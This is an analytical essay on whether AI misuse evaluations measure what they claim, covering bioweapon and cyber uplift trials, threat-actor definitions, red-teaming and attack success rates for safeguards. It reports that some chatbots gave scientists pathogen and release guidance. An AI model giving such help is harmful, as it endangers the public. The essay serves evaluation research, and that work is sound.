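# Construct validity of misuse measurements in frontier AI risk evaluation

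## What misuse evaluations are and what it means for one to be valid

Misuse evaluations test how much an advanced AI model could help a person or group do deliberate harm, especially through biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and abuse. Developers run them before releasing a model, and governments run their own. The results can be hard to reconcile. Leading models have outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but a trial in a real laboratory found that access to AI models did not significantly help novices.

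Both results may be correct. Whether they conflict depends on what each test measures, which is a question of construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what the tester intends to measure, which psychologists call the construct. Nobody can directly observe a construct, whether it is anxiety or "help given to a would-be attacker".

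### Four instruments

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three ways of testing for misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testing a model's safeguards is a fourth.

In an automated assessment, a program gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results, usually as the share of items the model got right. The formats range from multiple choice to long tasks in which the model uses software tools over many steps. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reviewing biological literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A developer can repeat such a test on every new model, but a fixed list of items is a poor imitation of a real attempt, in which someone tries something, fails and comes back with another question.

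In expert red-teaming, specialists play the role of the adversary. They might ask the model to plan an experiment, or test whether it can tell a promising idea from a poor one. They then produce a list of findings and a judgement. Zhang reports that Anthropic's exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplies a researcher's efforts but does not produce truly novel insights. Different experts, or the same experts with more resources, might have produced different findings.

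A human uplift trial measures the difference in performance between people who have access to a model and similar people who do not. Zhang's example is a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. This result seems at odds with that of the laboratory trial, which was also an uplift trial. The obvious difference is that the laboratory trial tested work at a bench rather than knowledge.

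Safeguard tests examine the refusal training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with misuse. Testers try to get the model to help with harmful goals, and a human or automated judge decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the judge found a success. Researchers use these rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another or that a new defence works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often cannot support these claims.

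Developers and legislators both use these numbers and lists to make decisions. By April 2026, on Zhang's count, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies, which are sets of if-then commitments to add certain protections if a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer might limit access to verified users, or keep the model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. A decision to let anyone download a model's weights is final, because nobody can recall the copies. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Developers of those models have heavier duties under the Act.

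The hardest of these decisions require showing that a model cannot provide dangerous help. After extensive tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A low score alone would not have ruled this out, because a dangerous model can also score low on a badly built test.

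### Capability, willingness and uplift

Discussions of misuse evaluation results often fail to distinguish between what a model can do, what it will do when asked, and how much a person gains from using it.

Capability is what the model can do when testers make a serious effort to draw it out, an effort that evaluators call elicitation. Willingness is the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests; the word is shorthand for a frequency and implies nothing about intentions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, keep the two apart in the same way, with task success rates on one side and rates of compliance or refusal on the other. Uplift belongs to a person using a model. If $Y$ is an outcome such as finishing a task, then

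$$\text{uplift} = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ with the model}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ without it}],$$

where both averages run over the same kind of people, with the same time and the same other resources.

Any of these quantities can be high while another is low. A highly capable model that refuses all harmful requests doesn't help an attacker until someone gets past the refusals. A model without safeguards may answer every request but provide little useful information. A model that is both capable and compliant can still add almost nothing if a search engine already offers the same information, or if the person lacks manual skill rather than knowledge. For this reason, many risk analyses focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already available. Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

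Much of the opening puzzle is resolved because the virology questions measure capability while the laboratory trial measures uplift, and a highly capable model can provide little uplift. Either result could still be a poor measure of its own quantity. The questions may reward something besides practical knowledge of virology, and the trial's difference, which was not statistically significant, is compatible with a modest real effect as well as with none.

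### What validity belongs to

The vocabulary for such doubts comes from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate about a test before it is published. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main innovation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers already knew how to check scores against a criterion, and how to define a universe of items and sample from it. A block test, for example, is useful to an employer if it predicts something the employer cares about, even if manipulating blocks is not part of the job. Construct validation is for cases where no criterion or universe of items is accepted by everyone as adequate. Misuse evaluation is such a case, because large AI-assisted attacks are too rare to serve as a criterion and evaluators cannot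 stage one.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation alone justifies using X to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, unlike a theory of ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Because a claim about what a test measures depends on whether the network's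 predictions hold, they write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) built this into a general theory. Messick treats validity as a property of what a score means and of the actions people take because of it. A score depends on the items, who responds to them, and the setting. The same virology result can therefore be good evidence that a model answers written questions of this kind better than experts do, but weak evidence that it would enable a novice to do the work. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. For example, success on olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

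Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. An arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does, so reading the score simply as "risk of crime" confuses the operationalization with the construct.

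*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) disagrees with Messick and holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition is simpler than Messick's and makes validity a fact about the test itself. It fits uplift awkwardly, because uplift depends on the person, the task and the other help available as well as on the model. The causal condition is still a useful check, because if a developer made a model much more helpful to an attacker and the score did not change, something would be wrong with the score.

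Reliability is a different matter, and it is not enough for validity. A reliable test gives about the same result each time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the distinction with height. They write each measurement as the true height plus an error,

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n,$$

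and if the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches $h$. Now suppose the figures come from dating profiles, where people overstate their height and men overstate it more than women. Each figure then carries a bias $b$ as well, and the mean approaches $h + b$. Collecting more profiles only fixes the wrong number more precisely. In the same way, a developer could run a question set a hundred times, report a very narrow confidence interval, and still have measured recall of textbook facts when the decision turned on practical help.

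### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick names two basic threats to construct validity and thinks both affect every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of what it should measure. A written biology test used to measure "help with a biological attack" leaves out manual skill, access to materials and the persistence to recover from failed attempts. Such omissions can bias the conclusion in either direction. A test without lab work may overstate what a novice gains, while a test that allows only one question per topic may understate it, because a real user could keep asking for weeks.

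Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick divides it into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. His example of difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers seem to know less than they do. Refusals can have the same effect in misuse testing. If a model refuses a dangerous question and the grading program marks the answer wrong, the capability score falls even though the model still has the capability, which someone could expose later by removing the refusals. Irrelevant easiness inflates scores. It arises when unintended clues reveal an answer or when the material is already familiar, for example because the test questions were in the model's training data.

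What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. In a study of what the model can do, skill at questioning a chatbot is irrelevant, and the evaluator will want to remove its influence by using the most skilled questioners available. In a study of what novices gain from the model, their lack of skill with it is part of what is being measured, so using expert questioners would make the measurement invalid.

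### From concept to score

It helps to know where a measurement failed. In *Measurement Validity* (2002), the political scientists Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels from an idea to a number. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt these levels to AI red-teaming. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | What it is | In an uplift trial | In a test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
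| Background concept | The loose bundle of meanings that people attach to a term | "AI helps terrorists" | "The model is safe" |
| Systematized concept | One of those meanings, with an exact definition | The gain over internet search, for people with a basic science degree, in the chance of finishing a specific task in eight weeks | The probability that a request from a defined range of harmful goals gets a response that violates a written policy |
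| Instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | Recruitment, tasks, time limits, marking rules | A set of requests, a way of making them, a judge |
| Score | The result of running the procedure | A difference between groups | An attack success rate |

Chouldechova and colleagues call the steps from level to level systematization, operationalization and execution. In their deliberately silly example of failure at the first step, an evaluator defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a judge could apply it perfectly, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety. People have to fix this kind of fault by debating the concept, because more data cannot repair it. Data does help with measurement errors in the later steps, such as a judge program whose verdicts depart from the written policy.

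Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep disputes about concepts separate from disputes about measurement. The two are easy to confuse in misuse work. One evaluator may call a model dangerous and another call it safe only because the first is thinking of a state programme and the second of a lone amateur. Both may have measured well. The second level is also the one that evaluators most often skip. Chouldechova and colleagues find red-teaming studies going straight from a vague idea of "safety" to prompts, judges and success rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list the misuse scenarios they should worry about.

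Once a definition is in place, several kinds of evidence bear on whether the score matches it. The description of ecological evidence here follows Vishwarupe and colleagues, and the rest follow Salaudeen and colleagues:

- Content: the tasks cover the relevant parts of the threat.
- Convergent: the score agrees with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant: the score separates the construct from others that should be distinct, such as general knowledge.
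- Criterion: the score matches or predicts an outcome that people already accept as a standard.
- Ecological: the conditions of the test resemble those of real use.

Messick does not require every kind of validity evidence. When one kind is unavailable, he lets the others count for more, provided that convergent and discriminant evidence support the meaning of the score and there is a compelling argument for using the score. For misuse evaluations, the missing kind is usually criterion evidence.

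## Defining the misuse to be measured

People often describe the worry about AI and biology as a model helping novices make a biological agent. Nobody can measure this without first specifying who counts as a novice, what they are making, how long they have and what they could have managed without the model. Studying the model will not provide these details. In draft guidance on misuse, NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the risk also depends on attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, and on society's defences. An evaluator therefore has to choose an attacker and a situation, and each choice changes what the final number means.

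### The choices in a definition

Definitions of misuse usually start with the actor. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible biological attackers into five levels, from groups of one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree to world-class teams that probably have state backing. Novices belong at the lowest level, but the term is imprecise. Among the company safety policies that Zhang surveyed, Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A history graduate fits Amazon's description but not OpenAI's, and a trial that recruited history graduates would probably get different results from one that recruited engineers.

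The definition also has to name a harm. Righetti studies epidemics, meaning outbreaks of a transmissible pathogen that cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. That excludes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues also propose testing for pandemic risks first, because the damage from toxins and non-transmissible pathogens is self-limiting. A definition that refers only to "a biological agent" covers toxins and both kinds of pathogen, although making a toxin and making a virus are different tasks.

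Misuse, as defined here, is deliberate. However, in comments on the second draft of NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argued that threat profiles should give more prominence to accidents. It expects well-intentioned users to cause a significant share of the harm, for example by following a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. A test for such accidents would need ordinary researchers as participants and would check whether the model gives correct warnings.

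The definition also needs to cover the route from the model to the harm. Making an agent is only one way to get one, and Righetti's list also includes theft and purchase. The kind of AI matters too, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) shows by contrasting two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies looked at biological design tools, specialised systems for work such as protein engineering, and concluded that these could not yet produce pandemic-level pathogens autonomously. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. The reports do not contradict each other, but the first framing suggests continued monitoring and the second suggests prevention. The distinction between the two kinds of AI may not last, because researchers expect general-purpose AI agents to start running the specialised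 tools for users.

Resources and time limit what an attacker can try. Zhang cites a dataset of terrorist cases in which about one in five attackers planned within ten days, while others took as long as three years. He also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could use more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If an evaluator gives the model five attempts at a problem and a real attacker could make a hundred, the score applies to an attacker with fewer resources than the one the evaluator has in mind.

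A definition of uplift also needs a comparison condition. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. This definition specifies no comparison condition, so it describes capability rather than uplift. Leaving out the comparison can change a study's conclusion. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The investigators concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but no group worked without a chatbot. When RAND randomly assigned 45 people to use the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, the plans made with the model did not score significantly higher.

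The "internet only" baseline is becoming hard to define because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. A developer who wants to know what a new release adds can instead use an older model as the baseline. The drawback is that small gains over each previous model could add up to a large gain over the internet.

Finally, the evaluator decides whether the model's safeguards are on or off. With safeguards on, the result describes what an ordinary user could gain today. With safeguards off, it describes what someone could gain after getting past them, or from a downloadable model whose safeguards users can strip out. (An attack success rate needs an equally explicit statement of the attacker's goals and methods.)

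### One worry, two definitions

The same sentence about novices describes different quantities depending on how an evaluator answers these questions. An evaluator could reasonably defend either of the two definitions below, whose details are illustrative.

| | Planning definition | Laboratory definition |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The gain over internet search in the quality of a written plan | The gain over internet search in the chance of completing a laboratory procedure |
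| "Novice" means | Someone who lacks knowledge of the subject | Someone who lacks practice at the bench |
| Task | Draft a plan for acquiring an agent, in two days | Carry out a harmless stand-in procedure, in eight weeks |
| Score | Marks from biodefence experts | Share of participants who finish |
| Reason to choose it | Without a workable plan, an attempt fails before it starts | A plan harms nobody until someone carries it out |
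| Leaves out | Manual skill, materials, persistence | Choosing an agent, obtaining materials secretly, releasing it |

The two definitions of a novice cover different sets of people. A laboratory technician who has never studied pathogens could be a novice under the planning definition but not the laboratory one, while a biology student who has passed every written exam but never handled a cell culture could be a novice only under the laboratory definition.

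*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes trials Anthropic has run on both planning and laboratory work. In the planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a rubric, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those without. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with basic protocols, Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift.

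This difference can't be credited to the definitions alone, because the pilot had eight participants and used an earlier model. Everyone in it also did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic took the good results as a hint that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't easily write down, may be less of a barrier than many believe, but eight people following basic protocols are weak evidence for that. Even two large, careful trials could disagree, though, because a model might greatly improve people's plans without improving their pipetting.

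*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, uses another defensible definition. It gave novices up to 13 hours on biology tasks that they could do at a computer, and measured their accuracy on set problems rather than their plans or laboratory work. Novices with models beat expert baselines on several of the benchmarks. A result for any of these three quantities could appear in a headline as "uplift for novices".

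### When success needs every step

A biological attack requires several things to go right one after another. If $p_i$ is the probability of getting through step $i$ after succeeding at all the earlier ones, then the probability of getting through all $n$ steps is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Suppose there are four steps. All the probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and they are not estimates of anything.

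| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0020 |
| Model helps with planning | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0022 |
| Model helps with laboratory work | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |
| Model helps with laboratory work and release | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0200 |

In the second and third rows, the model raises the chance of success at one step by eight percentage points. This raises the chance of overall success by a tenth when the step is planning, but makes it five times as high when the step is laboratory work. Help with step $i$ can multiply the overall chance by at most $1/p_i$, so even perfect help with planning could not raise it by more than a quarter. Readers therefore learn little about risk from a reported "eight points of uplift" unless they also know how hard that step is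 and what comes after it.

The last row shows why evaluators should also test steps in combination. Help with laboratory work multiplies the total by five and help with release doubles it, so together they multiply it by ten. Similarly, many of the experts Righetti interviewed did not think that any single technical step blocks every attempt. They compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese, where removing several has a multiplied effect. His threshold for concern therefore combines the two definitions above. A randomised trial would have to find that an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees can synthesise an influenza virus, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

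The formula simplifies real attempts. A better plan may also make the laboratory work easier, so help with planning may be worth more than the table shows. Someone who can buy or steal an agent skips the laboratory step. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations test help with designing and producing a pathogen, although researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well.

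The number of steps in an attack also affects which attackers matter most. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a large population of a few powerful actors and many weak ones. When an attack takes many steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, because weak ones nearly always fail at some step. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI model that made some steps nearly certain to succeed would have much the same effect as removing them. However, Montague (2023) notes that the conclusion about which actors are most dangerous may not hold if one step is much harder than the rest.

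### Whose uplift counts

Developers have mostly worried about novices. In Zhang's survey, seven of the twelve safety policies name someone below expert level in their sections on chemical and biological weapons, though several of these also name experts. This is partly because novices outnumber experts. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically hard, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

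Righetti's model provides figures for checking this argument, though they are his own judgements. He starts with about 150,000 people who have a doctorate in laboratory biology, of whom 20% could already synthesise a virus, and 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, of whom 1% could. In his scenario with a highly capable AI system, the shares rise to 40% and 11%. That adds 30,000 capable people with doctorates and 2 million with bachelor's degrees. He guesses that capable people with doctorates are ten times as likely to make an attempt in a given year. Even so, at his baseline rates, the bachelor's graduates would add more than six times as many attempts as the people with doctorates.

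Critics of novice studies argue that experts will benefit first. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model may be able to solve the one problem holding an expert back long before it can guide a beginner through a whole procedure. If so, novice trials will show uplift too late. Past attackers were often not beginners. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had members with scientific training, and the main suspect in the anthrax letters was a government biodefence researcher. But the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. In an interview with Transformer, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University took this to mean that people with the skill seldom want to use it for an attack.

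Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson criticize both sides, arguing that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They think this leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Their article is quoted in almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

The argument from numbers depends on models getting novices through the hardest step. Righetti assumes the ten-point rise in his scenario, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant gain. If models don't get novices past that step, the number of novices hardly matters, and how much models help experts becomes the more urgent question. A novice trial cannot answer that question, and a null result in one is not evidence that experts gain nothing. Experts can often finish the task already, so a study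 of them would need to measure something other than completion, such as time saved or whether they can attempt harder projects with a model.

### Describing the attacker in full

"Novice" and "expert" describe only how much a person knows. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and fixing the profile before the evaluation starts, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. The aim is to make results comparable between laboratories, or at least to show when they are not.

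| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it would change in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts an existing chatbot | Advances the state of the art | How hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities, from plain prompting to retraining it |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Which subtasks participants get for free because the attacker could already do them |
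| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Whether people work alone or divide roles over many sessions |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Which equipment and software participants may use |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget of the evaluation |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long participants have, including time to get used to the set-up |

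The table shows assumptions that the word "novice" leaves unstated in the running example, such as how long the attacker can keep working. A two-day planning trial matches someone who spends between a day and a week on the project. It could understate what a novice who can keep going for half a year would gain.

Zhang describes two profiles. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has little money and has been preparing for months. Because this person already knows the subject, Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning rather than recall of facts, and recruiting participants with doctorates rather than undergraduates. The other is a criminal group of five seeking quick profit from cyberattacks. The group has money and some skill with AI but knows little about its targets, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up research on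 a target over several sessions. A policy that called both "moderately capable actors" would obscure why they require different tests.

The taxonomy is a proposal, and Zhang did not test whether evaluators can apply it consistently. His examples suggest that they may struggle. He describes the graduate researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which is the lowest tier of AI skill, but codes the researcher at the second tier, for people who run their own models. He also codes the criminal group one tier higher than he describes it. An evaluator working from the researcher's code would give participants a model they control, while one working from the description would give them an ordinary chatbot.

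### How complete a threat model has to be

Peppin and colleagues think that most work on AI and biological risk skipped this step. They think that determining whether a model raises the risk requires a sound threat model, meaning a theory of how it would do so, and a robust way to test that theory. They reviewed four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks. The only two with a comparison group and full reporting, by RAND and OpenAI, found no statistically significant uplift. But Peppin and colleagues' more basic objection is that access to information is only an early stage of an attack. They knew of no empirical study that connected better information to success at later stages, and they recommend analysing the whole sequence of stages.

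The null results in this critique came from models of 2023 and early 2024. Anthropic's planning trials and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* have since found large gains, so the early studies are not good evidence about current models. The critique's objection about the chain has held up better, because both newer results concern written or computer-based work, and the laboratory trial tested one further part of the chain on its own. No study has followed the same people from a better plan to a better result in the laboratory.

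The case for acting anyway is that developers have to decide about releases now and may never have a complete threat model. Righetti, who cites Peppin and colleagues without setting out to rebut them, expects that people will have to make high-stakes decisions "under irreducible uncertainty", so he puts a number on every stage of one narrow scenario. He estimates that if AI systems crossed his threshold and nobody added protections, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were for a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

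A range that wide cannot settle a decision by itself, and agreement among reviewers who have read the same report is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. The exercise is still useful because it shows which assumptions most affect the answer, and therefore which ones critics should challenge. Anthropic took a more directly precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4, adding protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds, even though it had not shown that the model would.

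Pannu and colleagues doubt that evaluators should specify the threat so closely. They recommend testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make a pathogen more transmissible, instead of particular pathogens or scenarios. They endorse an earlier National Academies panel's view that it is futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. This is good advice for a test of what a model can do, where a narrow scenario could miss a new danger. It does not carry over to measuring uplift, because an uplift trial has to recruit people and give the control group resources to work with. If the evaluator does not specify the attacker in advance, the people who happen to sign up will determine what kind of attacker the trial represents.

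## Recruiting domain experts

Turning a threat model into a test takes knowledge that few machine-learning engineers have, such as which step of a laboratory procedure usually fails. Evaluators therefore recruit biologists, security researchers and other specialists to propose scenarios, probe the model, write questions and judge answers. A specialist who is well qualified for one of these tasks may be poorly suited to another.

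### Four jobs

Domain experts are needed first to supply scenarios, because evaluators can't test for a danger nobody has thought of. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red-teaming, one practitioner argues that experts from many fields must supply the first problems before an automated tool can be trained on them. This protects a test against construct underrepresentation, but only in areas the experts know about. If every scenario comes from a virologist, the tool may produce thousands of variations on laboratory work and none on how an attacker would obtain equipment.

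Experts who probe a model in conversation can tell when an answer is wrong or evasive and ask a better question. The result depends on the expert as well as the model, so this method suits a test of capability but not a test of what novices gain.

Question writers decide what counts as knowing the subject. A working virologist can ask about lab problems that seldom appear in textbooks and supply the right answers. But specialists may write about what they know best, leaving a test that covers their speciality better than it covers the threat.

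Judges need expertise mainly to notice what is missing. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians assessed chatbot answers in their own specialties. They had to mark an answer as problematic if, for example, it told an alcoholic how to quit without mentioning that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. A lay judge who doesn't know this would think the answer was helpful. In a misuse test, a lay judge could instead overestimate the danger by counting a fluent protocol as a success for the attacker, even though a missing step makes it useless.

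Evaluators can also have experts help write the criteria and non-experts apply them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-expert raters applied them with substantial agreement. This agreement shows that non-experts can apply expert criteria consistently, but not that the clinicians would have given the same ratings.

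### What biosecurity scientists reported

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. One of the scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had tested a model for an AI company before its release. He said the model explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment, described a plan for releasing the pathogen, and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A fixed test could not have produced this finding, because it contains only the questions its writers thought of.

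Another scientist, who remained anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. It returned 8,000 words. He judged, as a layperson could not have, that the protocol was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought that the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. But Google said its own biologists had found that the Gemini conversations contained only harmless, publicly available information. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding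 text and what someone would need to act.

These accounts are good evidence that models sometimes gave experts alarming answers. They can't show how often, because the scientists chose which conversations to share. They are also weak evidence of uplift, because they have no comparison group. A 2023 demonstration also lacked one. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, followed ChatGPT's advice on which materials to buy for a pathogen, and a colleague took the unassembled pieces to a White House meeting. The instructions were accurate, but a genetic engineer might have managed without them.

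### Experts and other testers on the same model

The cleanest way to find out what experts add would be to give experts and laypeople the same model, instructions and time, and compare what they find. Such comparisons are scarce, and some of the closest work comes from medicine.

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals. Their 376 prompts produced 1,504 responses across four versions of ChatGPT, and 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate. Six medically trained reviewers re-examined the results. Some errors needed no medical training to spot, such as a due date three months after a patient's last period. Others were subtler; one reviewer compared several answers and noticed that the model gave a fictional white patient a supportive family but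 made a Black patient divorced and alone. Because clinicians and technical people worked in teams, we cannot tell from the total what either group would have found alone.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected separate ratings from five physicians and ten laypeople. Both groups rated the same 90 answers from three models to health questions that people had posted online, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the answer. This design can show whether laypeople trust answers that physicians consider dangerous, but not how many medical errors laypeople would miss, because nobody asked them to look for any.

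Medical studies also tend to concern accidental harm. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop in which teams of three to five, with both clinical and technical members, looked for failures that would affect well-intentioned users. An expert's ability to recognise a bad answer probably carries over to misuse testing, but the scenarios don't, because someone planning harm asks different questions.

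Expertise in attacking AI models is different from domain expertise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that expert-guided attacks succeeded more often than random search, but mostly where random search already did well (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the experts seemed to amplify known weaknesses rather than find new ones. That comparison covers only ten combinations of model and harm type, across two models. Two methods with similar success rates may also have exposed different individual failures.

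Skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of subject knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on a contest in which people used AI to solve security puzzles. Of the participants who rated their expertise high in AI but low in such contests, 64% reached intermediate to high scores. The top scorers generally rated themselves high on both. An evaluator who recruits only on scientific credentials may therefore underestimate the model, because a microbiologist who rarely uses chatbots may not use one well.

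### What experts overlook

Experts are poorly placed to estimate what a beginner would gain from an answer. They fill gaps without noticing, so they may think incomplete instructions more useful than a novice would find them. They may also underrate an answer. For example, a biologist may dismiss an explanation as public knowledge because any biologist could find it, although a novice would not know what to search for. Asking experts to imagine themselves as novices doesn't remove either error. One reason to run uplift trials is that they avoid both errors by observing actual novices.

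Panel members may also all understand the threat through one discipline. Kuhn told the Times that the major problem for experienced attackers is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making the virus. A panel of molecular biologists could examine every laboratory step and miss this problem. Adding more molecular biologists would not help, but adding an expert on past weapons programmes might.

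Mixed panels are difficult because disciplines disagree about what counts as valid evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents from all backgrounds wanted more evidence about how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods of studying people produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and collaborated less across disciplines. If technical researchers run an evaluation, they may hire a biologist to write questions without asking whether a list of questions is the right instrument.

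### When experts disagree

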